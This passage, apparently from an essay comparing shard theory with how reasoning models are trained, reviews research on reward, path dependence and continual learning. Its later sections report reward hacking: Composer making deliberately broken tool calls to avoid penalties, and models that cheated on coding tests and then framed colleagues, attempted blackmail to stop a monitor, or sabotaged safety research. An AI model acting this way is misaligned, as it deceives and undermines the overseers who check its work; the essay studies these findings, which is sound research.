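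Shard theory describes a similar feedback loop in people. Turner reports that he is more inclined to make plans with friends when he is already with them. If being with friends activates his friendship shard, and the shard leads him to arrange more time with them, each meeting makes further reinforcement of the shard more likely.

### When the urn is a poor guide

The even spread of outcomes depends on the learner picking each activity with a probability exactly proportional to its weight. In *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014), the probability can instead depend on a function W of the weight. If the sum of 1/W(x) over all whole numbers x is finite, as it is when W(x) = x², the learner eventually picks only one activity. When feedback is weaker than proportional, the shares even out, as *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) notes in discussing clicks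 on recommended items. In people, boredom might weaken the feedback, and practice might strengthen it by making an activity more enjoyable. The urn model demonstrates that self-chosen experience can make identical learners diverge, but which rule people follow is an empirical question.

If football is more rewarding than drawing, so that each session adds 1.1 to its weight while each session of drawing adds 1, football's share eventually approaches 100 per cent for every child. Choosing one's own experience therefore amplifies inherited differences as well as luck. This fits the explanation shard theory's proponents give for why heritability rises with age.

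The starting weights matter too. *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) gives the distribution of the long-run share L:

L ~ Beta(w/Δ, b/Δ)

Here w and b are the starting weights, and Δ is the amount each pick adds. When all three equal 1, this is the even spread described above. Larger starting weights make the outcomes more alike.

| Starting weights (each pick adds 1) | Middle 90 per cent of long-run shares |
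|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 5% to 95% |
| 10 and 10 | 32% to 68% |
| 50 and 50 | 42% to 58% |

A reasoning model probably resembles a learner with large starting weights, because pretraining has already given it strong habits. Several copies of it might therefore end up quite similar even if each chose its own tasks. The table can't show how similar they would be, because there is no agreed way to express a pretrained habit in the urn's units.

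### Choices that remain within a fixed task

With a fixed task list, the developer decides which problem comes next, but the model still generates its own solutions, and training strengthens whichever successful ones it produces. The same kind of feedback can therefore arise within a single task.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, showed this with a very small learner that had 20 possible answers, 3 of them correct and equally rewarded. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, using five random seeds. When the three correct answers started out equally likely, one of them came to dominate in each run. The first answer dominated in three runs, and the other two in one run each.

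The result changed when the learner began with a slight preference. With starting shares of 41, 32 and 27 per cent among the correct answers, the first answer won all five runs. Five runs are too few to show that it always would, since an answer with only a 55 per cent chance of winning each run would win all five about one time in twenty. But the outcome is in the direction expected from the urn with unequal starting weights. Copies of one base model share their initial preferences, so they may reach the same result even when several answers earn the same reward.

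Theorists disagree about why this narrowing happens. Lochab and colleagues calculate that one correct answer's lead over another grows on average with every update, in proportion to the gap between their probabilities. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, find no such average growth. In their analysis, GRPO preserves the proportions among correct solutions on average, but sampling noise makes those proportions drift until only a few solutions remain. Lochab and colleagues model an update as a change to the raw scores from which a network computes its probabilities, while Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar model training as a flow of the probabilities themselves. Neither description is exact for a real language model, because all its solutions share the same weights.

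The learning algorithm also matters. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar predict that STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions, will turn any early lead of one correct solution into complete dominance. They predict that DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, will instead push correct solutions towards equal probability. If they are right, an early accident could determine what a model learns under STaR but have little lasting effect under DPO. This would count against the strong form of the path-dependence thesis, according to which almost all current methods produce large differences.

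*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that basic policy-gradient training keeps reducing the variety of a model's answers even after the model solves every training problem. Standard GRPO would not, because the advantages are all zero when every rollout in a group succeeds. To counter the narrowing directly, Lochab and colleagues modified GRPO to give rare correct solutions more of the credit. The change increased the variety of correct solutions in tests on language models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, while keeping single-attempt accuracy competitive.

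All this work concerns solutions to problems. Two motives that earn equal reward, such as wanting to finish a task and wanting to please its grader, might compete in a similar way if they led to different rollouts. But when both motives are active in the same successful rollout, GRPO strengthens them together, and neither has to displace the other.

### What averaging parallel attempts does

A person learns from one event before the next one begins. In GRPO, the same weights generate eight or more rollouts on a task, and a single update usually covers many tasks. Averaging over all these rollouts reduces the influence of any one lucky attempt.

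The urn can show how large this effect might be. If the learner makes eight picks before its weights change, then adds 1/8 for each pick, each batch still adds 1 in total. The long-run share still averages 50 per cent, but its standard deviation falls from 29 percentage points to 11. With 256 picks in each batch it falls to 2, so copies of the learner would look almost identical even though each one chose all its own activities.

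Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's analysis of GRPO fits this pattern. In their model, noise shrinks as 1/√B, where B is the number of samples in a batch, so quadrupling the batch size halves the noise. Larger batches slow the drift towards a few solutions but don't stop it. If Lochab and colleagues are right about the average growth, averaging offers less protection, because an existing lead will grow however many rollouts developers average. Training copies of one model with different batch sizes would help distinguish the two explanations.

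So averaging over large batches is another reason two reasoning models might turn out alike when two people would not. An experimenter who finds little path dependence in a large-batch run should repeat the run with small batches before drawing a conclusion about shard theory.

### Silver and Sutton's case for continuous experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) argue, for reasons unrelated to shard theory, that AI systems should learn from long streams of experience instead of short exchanges. They observe that in current systems, little or no information usually carries over from one episode to the next, and the system aims only at outcomes within the current episode. For people and other animals, experience is a continuous stream that lasts for years, so they can correct themselves over time and pursue distant goals, such as better health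 or a new language.

Their main concern is capability. They expect developers to run out of human data that can improve a strong system, and they argue that any fixed method of generating artificial data will soon fall behind the system it trains. A learner that acts in the world would produce new data as it improved. One of their examples is a health assistant that monitors a person's sleep, activity and diet for many months and adjusts its advice to long-term trends. Individual steps might bring no immediate benefit, or even do short-term harm, and still contribute to the goal.

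The essay extends Sutton's 2019 view that the largest advances come from machines that learn with a great deal of computing power and little built-in knowledge, as The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises it. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a system that proves mathematical theorems, as evidence that the change may have begun. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years, then used reinforcement learning to generate 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

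AlphaProof is good evidence that a system can learn from data it generates itself, but much weaker evidence for the value of an unbroken stream of experience, because a failed proof has no lasting consequences in the world and the next attempt can start afresh. Silver and Sutton also don't address whether continuous experience would produce more human-like values. If shard theory is right, a system trained as they propose would be a better test of it than today's reasoning models. Developers would also find its values harder to predict, because its own early choices would shape its later training.

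### How far training has moved in this direction

Developers have since lengthened the tasks on which they train and use these models. In November 2025, OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to continue one task across several context windows by compressing its history when it ran out of room. It also said the trained model had worked for more than 24 hours on some tasks in internal tests. Typical training episodes may be much shorter, but developers seldom publish their length.

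Within a long task, a deleted file stays deleted and a poor early decision can cause trouble hours later. Researchers can therefore observe some of the self-management that short episodes rule out. For example, an agent might move a distracting file out of its working folder to avoid returning to that file. The environment still resets when the task ends.

When a model generates its own tasks, the developer has less control over what it trains on next. In Absolute Zero, a method published in May 2025, a single language model writes programming problems and solves them, while a Python interpreter checks the results. The model gets no reward for proposing a problem that it always or never solves. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus the success rate, so a problem it solves a quarter of the time gets 0.75. Training then makes the model more likely to propose the kinds of problem that were rewarded,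 which creates a loop like the child's choice between drawing and football. The loop is narrower than a person's because the reward favours problems of suitable difficulty and the interpreter must be able to check every problem.

Developers have also begun training models with many agents. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, it said that the model could direct up to 100 sub-agents through as many as 1,500 tool calls on one task. Moonshot AI trained the coordinating agent with reinforcement learning and kept the sub-agents' weights fixed. A child's companions, by contrast, are also learning, and they remember how the child treated them.

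Long tasks delay the reset, self-generated tasks give the model some choice of experience, and many-agent tasks add other actors whose behaviour matters. None of these changes combines all three features the way a human life does.

### Repetition in human life

The contrast with people may be exaggerated. A child eats breakfast every morning, walks the same route to school and sits through the same kinds of lesson. In the juice story, similar situations recur and reward strengthens whatever worked. That mechanism doesn't need one unbroken stream of experience, as long as the learner keeps what it has learned between events, as a reasoning model does during training. Earlier habits can also support later ones across episodes, as when practice on easier arithmetic problems made harder ones solvable.

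People don't choose all their experiences either, since parents and teachers set much of a child's timetable. Suppose that in the urn model one activity in ten comes from a timetable split equally between drawing and football, and the child chooses the rest. An early lead for football then shrinks, on average, by about 21 per cent for every tenfold increase in total experience. If half the activities come from the timetable, it shrinks by about 68 per cent. Enough assigned experience would erase the effects of early luck, but this could take longer than a lifetime if only one activity in ten is assigned.

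The objection holds for claims about how reward strengthens behaviour in a particular context. It is less convincing for claims about how a whole set of values develops, because adults partly choose which situations they repeat. Someone goes to the same café every morning because earlier visits were pleasant, and each visit is another opportunity for reinforcement. When a developer schedules a task a thousand times, the repetition doesn't depend on what the model was rewarded for earlier.

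### What experimenters can still test

Resets and fixed tasks make it easier to test whether values are context-activated influences. The test needs a complete record of rewards, which developers can keep for a reasoning model but nobody could keep for a child. Developers can also test whether a model prefers its task to its reward, if both options lie within the episode. They would need a different test to detect a plan to give up reward now for influence after the reset.

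Developers can still experiment with the reward schedule. But if they reliably produced a chosen value while also choosing every task, they would have shown only that they can control a learner that can't look for other experiences. A learner that chose its own tasks might avoid the situations designed to change it.

This gap affects path dependence more than any other testable thesis. Different values in copies trained in different orders would still support it, even though the fixed task list and the averaging both make large differences less likely. If the copies end up alike, that is little evidence about people, because the experiment has removed one of the main ways people's early differences could grow. Claims about how people steer themselves over months or years, by changing their friends, homes or habits, can't be tested until episodes last long enough for those choices to affect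 what the learner meets later.

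## Checking whether learning continues after training

People keep learning until they die, but a reasoning model's weights usually stop changing when its developers release it. Whether this difference invalidates the comparison depends on which part of a model's history corresponds to a human life.

### What counts as a model's lifetime

The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. A person's existence begins at birth, but a model's could begin with its first training step or its release.

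If we treat the training run as the model's lifetime, the model does learn continually, because each update builds on the last. The only remaining objection is that this lifetime ends early. Shard theory's proponents rely on this reading, since they compare AI training with human learning within a lifetime.

If a model's deployment is compared to a human lifetime, training corresponds to evolution, or to evolution and childhood together. The model starts deployment with its values already in place, and every conversation starts from the same weights. No reward strengthens any of the model's computations during deployment, so the process that shard theory describes doesn't occur.

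| Claim | Training run as lifetime | Deployment as lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Reward forms values | Testable | Not testable while the weights are fixed |
| Several values influence one decision | Testable | Testable |
| Established values resist later change | Testable late in the run | Testable only if developers keep updating the model |
| Values shift over decades | Testable only over the length of the run | Not testable while the weights are fixed |

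A compromise is to treat training as childhood and deployment as adulthood. On that view, the model stops changing once it reaches adulthood, so the objection applies fully to claims about adults but not to claims about childhood.

### Byrnes's argument about frozen networks

In-context learning lets a language model adapt to whatever is in its input without changing its weights. Some people think this makes fixed weights matter little, but Byrnes argued in 2026 that it can't replace continual learning. Continual learning, in his sense, is what happens to a game-playing program over a million games, or to a person over 20 years in a new career. The learner acquires new ways of thinking as well as new facts by permanently changing its own parameters.

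His main example is a deep Q-network, a program that learns to play Atari games by reinforcement learning. Suppose developers train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each next move of a deep Q-network as the latter learns the game Breakout from random weights over a million iterations. They then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play by repeatedly choosing the move it predicts is most likely.

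To keep imitating the Q-network as it improves, the transformer would have to work out how further updates change that network's weights. Its own weights no longer change, so it could use only its activations, the temporary values it computes while processing its input. Byrnes thinks a frozen transformer can't do this for millions of updates. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could, because it could search all possible programs and find the Q-network's learning algorithm. Training a real transformer finds only the closest match that a transformer can compute, and Byrnes says his argument still holds if the transformer can write out thousands of steps of reasoning.

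He concludes that the only practical way to find out what millions of updates would produce is to carry them out. But then the learning happens through those updates, not in the frozen imitator.

He applies the same reasoning to people. A language model may imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying an area of mathematics. But it can't imitate how Joe learns well enough to reproduce what he would be able to do after years in a field that is missing from the training data. Notes wouldn't help enough either, because no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of the expert she could become by 35.

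The argument is convincing for long sequences of updates. It is less clear how many updates in-context learning can imitate, because Byrnes accepts research showing that it can imitate a few. He also believes that a model given a textbook on a completely unfamiliar science would fail to understand and extend it, but he supports this mainly with thought experiments.

Acquiring a value may take less learning than acquiring expertise. A woman who comes to love gardening at 40 already knows what gardens are, and the juice-shard forms after a few drinks of juice. Byrnes's argument is strongest where a learner has to build many new concepts on top of one another, so it doesn't rule out a frozen model imitating a simple change of preference.

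### The reply that reasoning models also learn from reward

A reader objected that reasoning models don't learn by imitation alone, and Byrnes conceded that he had mixed up several claims. He thinks, though without great confidence, that imitation supplies most of what today's language models can do, but his argument doesn't depend on this. His broader claim is that no kind of training, including RLVR, can teach a network to run a large-scale learning algorithm in its activations after its weights are frozen.

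This answer helps anyone testing shard theory on training runs, because RLVR changes a model's weights in response to reward. During training, the model is therefore more like the Q-network than the frozen imitator. Byrnes's argument counts against treating a deployed copy like a child who is still learning.

Another critic expected that occasional fine-tuning, or training a model on its own reasoning, would be enough for continual learning. Byrnes agrees that such a system would qualify, because its weights would keep changing, but he doubts that it would work well. In particular, he doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights.

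### Longer contexts and memory stores

The June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* rejects the idea that models can do without weight updates, but first gives the best case for it. New employees often take six months to become useful, so a model that could keep six months of work in its context window might become just as useful with its weights unchanged.

The essay objects that the stored context would grow with every new experience. People compress what they learn, which helps them generalise. Models also tend to perform worse in very long contexts. The essay cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that this can happen when developers train a model on short contexts and then serve it with long ones.

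Many products instead use memory stores, which save information outside the model for later retrieval. Shivam reports in *Chatbots to always-on AI* that OpenAI introduced persistent agents called Dots in September 2026, which retain context across projects and keep working after a session ends. Meta's Muse agent also remembers details about its user. A reader asked Byrnes whether an agent that records someone's favourite colour in a database is learning continually. Byrnes said that wasn't what he meant by the term. The reader called the restriction arbitrary, arguing that the database could eventually hold the contents of a thousand textbooks not yet written.

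For values, how the memory works matters more than what we call it. Suppose an agent saves the note "this user was hurt when I hid a mistake" and retrieves it whenever a mistake comes up. The note then influences decisions in a particular context, as a shard does. But reward didn't strengthen the thinking that led to an honest admission. The agent's existing tendencies determined what it wrote down and whether it acts on the note later, and deleting the note removes the influence. A memory store can therefore imitate the effects of a value, but it doesn't test shard theory's account of how values form.

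### Writing experience into the weights

In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) describe a faster way to make in-context learning last. They trained a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weight changes for another network. It reads a document once and produces a small add-on for a language model, called a LoRA adapter. The model can then answer questions about the document without having it in context.

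The hypernetwork has 309 million parameters, and the main experiments used a version of Google's Gemma 2 with about 2 billion. Training compared the model's answers in two conditions, with the document in its input and with only the adapter, and reduced the difference between them:

minimise KL( p(y | x, c; θ) ‖ p(y | x; θ + ΔW) )

Here c is the document, x a question and y an answer. The model's original weights are θ, and ΔW is the change that the hypernetwork generates. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when they match.

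On SQuAD, a reading test, the adapted model achieved 82.5 per cent of the score that the same model got with the passage in its prompt. Writing a passage into the weights took less than a second, while a conventional method that trains on generated questions took more than 100 seconds. In a simpler test, the model had to recall a four-digit number hidden in filler text. The hypernetwork had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, but recall stayed close to perfect up to about 40,000 tokens, five times what the model could normally read at once.

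The method makes information last, but it addresses only part of Byrnes's argument because the formula trains the hypernetwork to reproduce what the frozen model would have done with the document in its input. If that model couldn't understand an unfamiliar science from a textbook, there is little reason to expect an adapter trained to match its answers to do better. Reward also doesn't affect what the adapter strengthens. Charakorn and colleagues suggest storing safety instructions this way, but their tests mostly concern facts.

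*Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (Hernández-Lobato, 2026) proposes a hypernetwork that updates its estimate of the right weights throughout a session, instead of reading the context once. The paper specifies how to compare this method with in-context learning and retrieval.

In Google Research's "sleep" method, a model alternates between use and offline training. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model moves recent information from short-term components into new long-term parameters. It then generates its own practice examples and trains on a selection of them. When it learned new languages one after another, it forgot almost nothing of the earlier ones.

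*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, November 2026) reported that a model with 27 billion weights had improved itself by editing its weights directly. Its best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 unseen maths problems. However, The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) points out that every session began from the original weights, so the gains didn't build on one another.

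| Method | What produces the weight changes | Do later changes build on earlier ones? | Reported tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA | A hypernetwork reading a document | No, each document gets its own adapter | Mainly facts and reading comprehension |
| Google's sleep method | Offline training on recent input and generated examples | Yes | Languages, recall, facts and maths |
| Self-rewriting | The model's own edits | No, each session restarts | Mainly maths |

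None of these tests shows what happens to a model's values when its weights change. Google's method comes closest to full continual learning, but a model that remembers a language it learned earlier may not keep its commitment to honesty.

### Deployed systems that learn from their users

Most developers keep deployed weights fixed for practical reasons. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. Brains seem to reduce the problem by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus while the neocortex changes gradually. A model that changes is also harder to trust. Gabe Goodhart, an IBM software architect interviewed in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, says customers expect a system that worked yesterday to work today.

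Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has nevertheless used feedback from its users to train a deployed model called Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that in each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns the users' responses into rewards, and uses those rewards to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor releases the new version if it passes a set of tests, as often as every five hours.

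In a comparison between versions, the share of Composer's edits that users kept rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. Training also reinforced two ways of avoiding bad rewards. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer used a tool incorrectly, so Composer began to make deliberately broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less often and changed the reward.

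The clarifying questions are a good example of reward creating a tendency that a particular context activates, in a model that is already deployed. They fit shard theory, but any account in which reward strengthens behaviour would also predict them. Jackson and colleagues report figures for edits, complaints and speed, but none for honesty, willingness to accept correction or anything else that most people would call a value.

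Composer's experience is also less personal than a human's. One set of weights learns from many users, and Jackson and colleagues say that the noisy feedback requires large batches. As in ordinary GRPO training, averaging over each batch makes it unlikely that one striking encounter will change the model much.

*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a framework that trains personal agents while they are in use, which is closer to how a person learns over a lifetime. The agents learn from what follows each action, including a user's corrections and repeated requests. Similar services are becoming available to businesses. In November 2026, Inc. Russia reported that the start-up Trajectory lets customers retrain open models on feedback from their own products, and that its clients include the legal software company Harvey. An agent that learned from one person for years would be a much better subject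 for testing shard theory than a chatbot that no longer learns, provided that someone recorded its rewards and measured its values along the way.

### Measuring dispositions across updates

Outsiders have occasionally detected changes in a deployed model's behaviour. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared tests of ChatGPT-5 in long conversations from August and October 2025. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, and by October that ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results were similar both times, which makes a difference in testing procedure a less likely cause. But outsiders can't tell from these tests what OpenAI had changed, or whether rewards from users had anything to do with it.

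Models also vary from one answer to the next, so a small difference between versions may be due to chance. To account for this, Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, first compared two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. He then fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the share of harmful advice from none to all, and measured how much their behaviour changed. One set of 180 questions tested whether the models would turn down resources or powers that their tasks didn't need. Another 180 tested whether they would accept being stopped or modified.

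Training on harmful advice shifted behaviour far more than training on correct advice did, and the method could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. But Qwen3.5-9B, the model that reasons before answering, answered like a model trained only on correct advice even when three quarters of its training advice was harmful. With its reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share increased, in line with changes in its internal activations.

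So a reasoning model's disposition can change without visibly affecting its usual answers. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off, advice that also applies to anyone tracking a model that learns from its users. His experiment used deliberate fine-tuning on two small models, so it doesn't show how much ordinary user feedback would change a model like Composer.

Frequent updates also make gradual changes harder to detect. Suppose each update makes a model 0.05 percentage points less willing to be stopped. Comparing consecutive versions would not reveal the change. After 60 updates, which would take under two weeks at Cursor's fastest pace, the total drop would be 3 points. That might be detectable, but only by comparing the latest version with the original.

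### Does valuing something require lasting change?

Most research on continual learning is about whether a model can acquire new knowledge. Shard theory raises a different issue, because a value can keep influencing decisions after learning stops. If a drug prevented all further lasting change in a mother's brain, she would presumably still love her children the next day. What she would lose depends on whether the value is forming for the first time, growing stronger, or being examined by her.

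Forming a shard means strengthening computations, so by definition it requires lasting change. A training run provides that change, and some of a model's apparent values settle early in the run. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four base models on example conversations and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. In one Llama model, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after 9 per cent of the training steps. The models learned these stated opinions by imitating examples, so the results are weak evidence about how reward forms values, but they do show that lasting change during training can be enough to establish a stance.

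Fixed weights after release therefore don't prevent researchers from testing how values first form. But the test can't cover values that begin late, such as a new parent's attachment to a child, unless the developers keep training the model.

**Later strengthening** also requires lasting change, which later stages of training can supply. Bhatia and colleagues took fine-tuned models and trained them further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They concluded that this seldom altered the models' existing values, and they explain that both answers in a pair usually expressed similar values, so the training did little to favour one value over another. When they built pairs whose answers expressed different values, the models' stances changed.

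However, ordinary pairs sometimes had a large effect. On climate change, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 27 percentage points with one training algorithm, 20 with another and 1 with a third. Stability after the first stage may therefore reflect the data and the algorithm more than any tendency of established values to resist change.

Developers who update a deployed model may also build stability in. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, summarises the objective of repeated alignment training as a quantity to minimise:

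L = L_pref + λR − γM

L_pref measures how badly the model meets current preferences, and R measures how far it has moved from its earlier, approved behaviour. M is an optional term that uses records of past preferences, and λ and γ are the weights on R and M. With a large λ, a model's old values would survive new rewards because its developers penalised change. An experimenter who overlooked the penalty might attribute their survival to shards defending themselves.

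Researchers can test strengthening during training. They can also test it in systems such as Composer if someone measures those systems' values, but they can't test it over the decades of a human life.

**Reflection on one's own values.** A reasoning model can do some of this without weight changes. Within a single conversation, it can notice that two of its aims conflict and decide which should take priority. Kaplan's results suggest that thinking before answering can override an altered inclination. But filling the reasoning phase with meaningless text seemed to produce roughly half the effect of the model's own reasoning, so some of what looks like reflection may depend little on the content of that reasoning.

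Reflection can also change people's values. A man who concludes that he has neglected his friends may feel and act differently for years. A frozen model loses its conclusion when the conversation ends unless a memory store saves it, and even then the weights that produced the conflict stay the same. Researchers can therefore use a frozen model to study how reflection affects a decision, but not whether reflection changes a value.

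During training, GRPO can reinforce a model's reflections if they appear in successful rollouts. That tests whether reward strengthens reflection, but it doesn't explain Udell's harder case, in which an adult comes to see an old mistake differently with no new reward or punishment. To study that in a model, researchers would need to let its reflections change its weights without a grader's approval, then check whether its later decisions also changed.

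## Examining what the rewards are about

In shard theory's examples, sugar and a friend's smile strengthen the preceding thoughts, while embarrassment weakens them. In RLVR, a program rewards a correct answer or code that passes its tests. A model trained only on such tasks may never receive a reward for anything like friendship. Its values may still change, because the habits that help it finish proofs and programs may also affect how it treats people.

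### Which dispositions can a maths reward strengthen?

Reward strengthens a disposition if rollouts that show it succeed more often than rollouts that don't. A considerate remark doesn't make a proof more likely to be correct, so it gets no net reinforcement, like the baby's leg twitch. Kindness and reward are more closely linked in human life, because the person who smiles has just experienced the other person's behaviour.

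Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, derive a formula for this effect. They assume that training maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Once training reaches the best possible balance, the probability of a line of reasoning r is

p_after(r) = p_before(r) × exp(g(r)/β) / Z

Here g(r) is the chance that this line of reasoning succeeds, β sets the size of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table shows the formula's results for invented success rates. Each disposition starts in half of the rollouts, and β is 0.5.

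| Disposition | Success rate with it | Success rate without it | Share of rollouts afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the work | 60% | 20% | 69% |
| Considerate remarks | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Gaming weak tests | 90% | 40% | 73% |
| Stopping to ask the user | 10% | 40% | 35% |

In this example, stopping to ask becomes rarer because nobody is there to answer, so the task usually stays unfinished. The developers may never have meant to discourage asking. A typical RLVR task also gives an honest admission of failure the same zero as a false claim of success that fails the tests, whereas a child who admits that she hasn't done her homework may get some credit for telling the truth. Rewards for finishing can therefore favour finishing by any means, and o3's readiness to break a promise in order to complete a task may be an example.

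The formula describes only the model's responses to prompts it trains on. In the analysis by Cho and colleagues, a reward that is zero outside coding leaves an ideally trained model's reply to a grieving user unchanged. But a real network uses the same weights for coding and for consoling people, so training on one can affect the other, and only experiments can show how much.

### Habits that spread beyond the rewarded task

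*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, warns that a program can score outputs reliably and still reward the wrong thing. It rates the gap between the check and the real goal as small for maths problems with exact answers and small to medium for code with tests. Maths rewards commonly fail when the scoring program misreads an answer or the answer gets cut off. In code, weak tests can let a model pass without solving the problem, so code rewards are more likely than maths rewards to strengthen corner-cutting.

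A reward for solving maths problems can still teach a model to prefer a particular answer format, even when the user asks for another. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on grade-school problems, using a reward that required the final answer in a box. They then asked for the answer after four hash signs instead. Before training, the model followed this request 95 per cent of the time. After training, compliance fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs, and almost all the non-compliant answers used the box. In the fifth run, compliance rose by 2.5 points.

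The experiment shows that rewarding correct answers can strengthen a habit that overrides a user's request, although a preference for boxes is not a moral value. The differences between the five runs are also relevant to path dependence, since all began from the same model and had the same kind of reward.

Training can also affect how confidently a model works. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) identifies a direction in the internal activations of Qwen3-8B that tracks the model's estimate of how likely its current approach is to succeed. The paper calls this estimate "value", a technical term unrelated to moral values or shards. Pushing the activations towards high value made the model go back to correct itself less often, and pushing them the other way made it do so more often.

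The team then trained 50 copies of the model with DPO, a form of preference training. Each copy learned to choose a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. The preferred word had the highest internal value on the list in 36 per cent of trials, up from 21 per cent before training. When the researchers asked 20 of these models to use their preferred words as names in a program, the models wrote shorter code with fewer explanatory comments, so learning to prefer a word had also affected how much they explained unrelated work. But Jiang and colleagues did not use RLVR, so their experiment only suggests how a reward for correct answers might make a model more confident or more persistent.

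### Misbehaviour that spreads from gaming tests

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to game coding tasks during reinforcement learning also became misaligned elsewhere, for example by sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of misbehaviour produces a much wider range. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) replicated the central findings in a smaller, open-source training environment.

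The researchers started with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model already trained to follow instructions. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution could not pass. The prompt included hints about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran or hard-coding the expected answers. Training used GRPO and took only 24 updates. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model in a repaired environment where these tricks didn't work.

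Afterwards, the researchers tested the models in three ways:

- The model works as a trading assistant and learns that its role will expand if one more human colleague is caught breaking the rules. It has a chance to frame someone.
- The model learns that its company will soon introduce a monitor that can detect misaligned AI, and it has information that it could use for blackmail to stop this.
- An automated auditor puts the model through 101 scenarios, and a judge scores eight kinds of misbehaviour.

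The researchers combined the results into a single misalignment score, with higher numbers meaning more misalignment. The score rose as the models learned to cheat, but did not rise in runs that never learned to cheat. The five runs in which models cheated ended with scores between 0.25 and 0.36. Their training had not involved blackmail or false accusations, so a reward for passing tests had changed how the models treated people.

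Another set of runs used the same problems and reward but changed the prompt to say that the model's only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. Models trained with this method, called inoculation prompting, still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never cheated.

### Why permission made a difference

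Shard theory can explain this result. When a model cheats without permission, the thoughts that lead to cheating may include a willingness to ignore what the developers want, and reward strengthens that willingness along with the cheating. When the model has permission, it can cheat while trying to do as it was told, so reward strengthens that more innocent motive instead.

The imitation prior could also explain the spread. Human text associates cheating with dishonest and selfish people, so a model that learns to cheat may start to act like such a person in general. Jose and Stastny also attribute the spread to an existing association between cheating and misalignment. They tried to break that association in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward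 hacking, even when an opponent argued against it.

After the same reinforcement learning, however, these models were more misaligned than the ones that had never seen the documents. Their four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than all five of the ordinary cheating runs. Of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, only the actual division gives so large a difference (p = 0.008). The documents changed what the model said about cheating but did not prevent the harmful generalisation.

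However, when the researchers invented documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical stances, models that later learned to cheat adopted those stances. How a narrow reward generalizes therefore depends partly on what the model has read. A baby has read nothing, so there is no reason to expect its rewards to generalize in the same way.

The two explanations are compatible. Pretraining may supply the model's picture of itself as a cheat, and reward may then strengthen that picture, as shard theory would allow. The experiment supports the claim that reward can strengthen more than the behaviour it was meant for, but it does not support the claim that a learner without pretraining would start treating people badly after gaming a few tests.

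### How often does misbehaviour spread?

The protective effect of permission is not fully established. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues (2026), in another replication, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting on the models they tested. The spread of misalignment also varies between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports the results of fine-tuning models on insecure code, a common way to produce emergent misalignment without reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o became more misaligned on all six tests. But of 12 open models, only two became misaligned in both runs, and three more in one run.

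Both of the consistently affected models had more than 200 billion weights. Models that behaved better at the start also tended to deteriorate more. Llama-3.3-70B has only 70 billion weights, yet it became misaligned in the reinforcement learning experiment, so any size threshold probably depends on the training method.

Jose and Stastny's environment was also extreme, because only cheating could earn reward. In ordinary RLVR, most problems have honest solutions, and a model that finds them has less to gain from cheating.

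### Honest answers that strengthen bad reasoning

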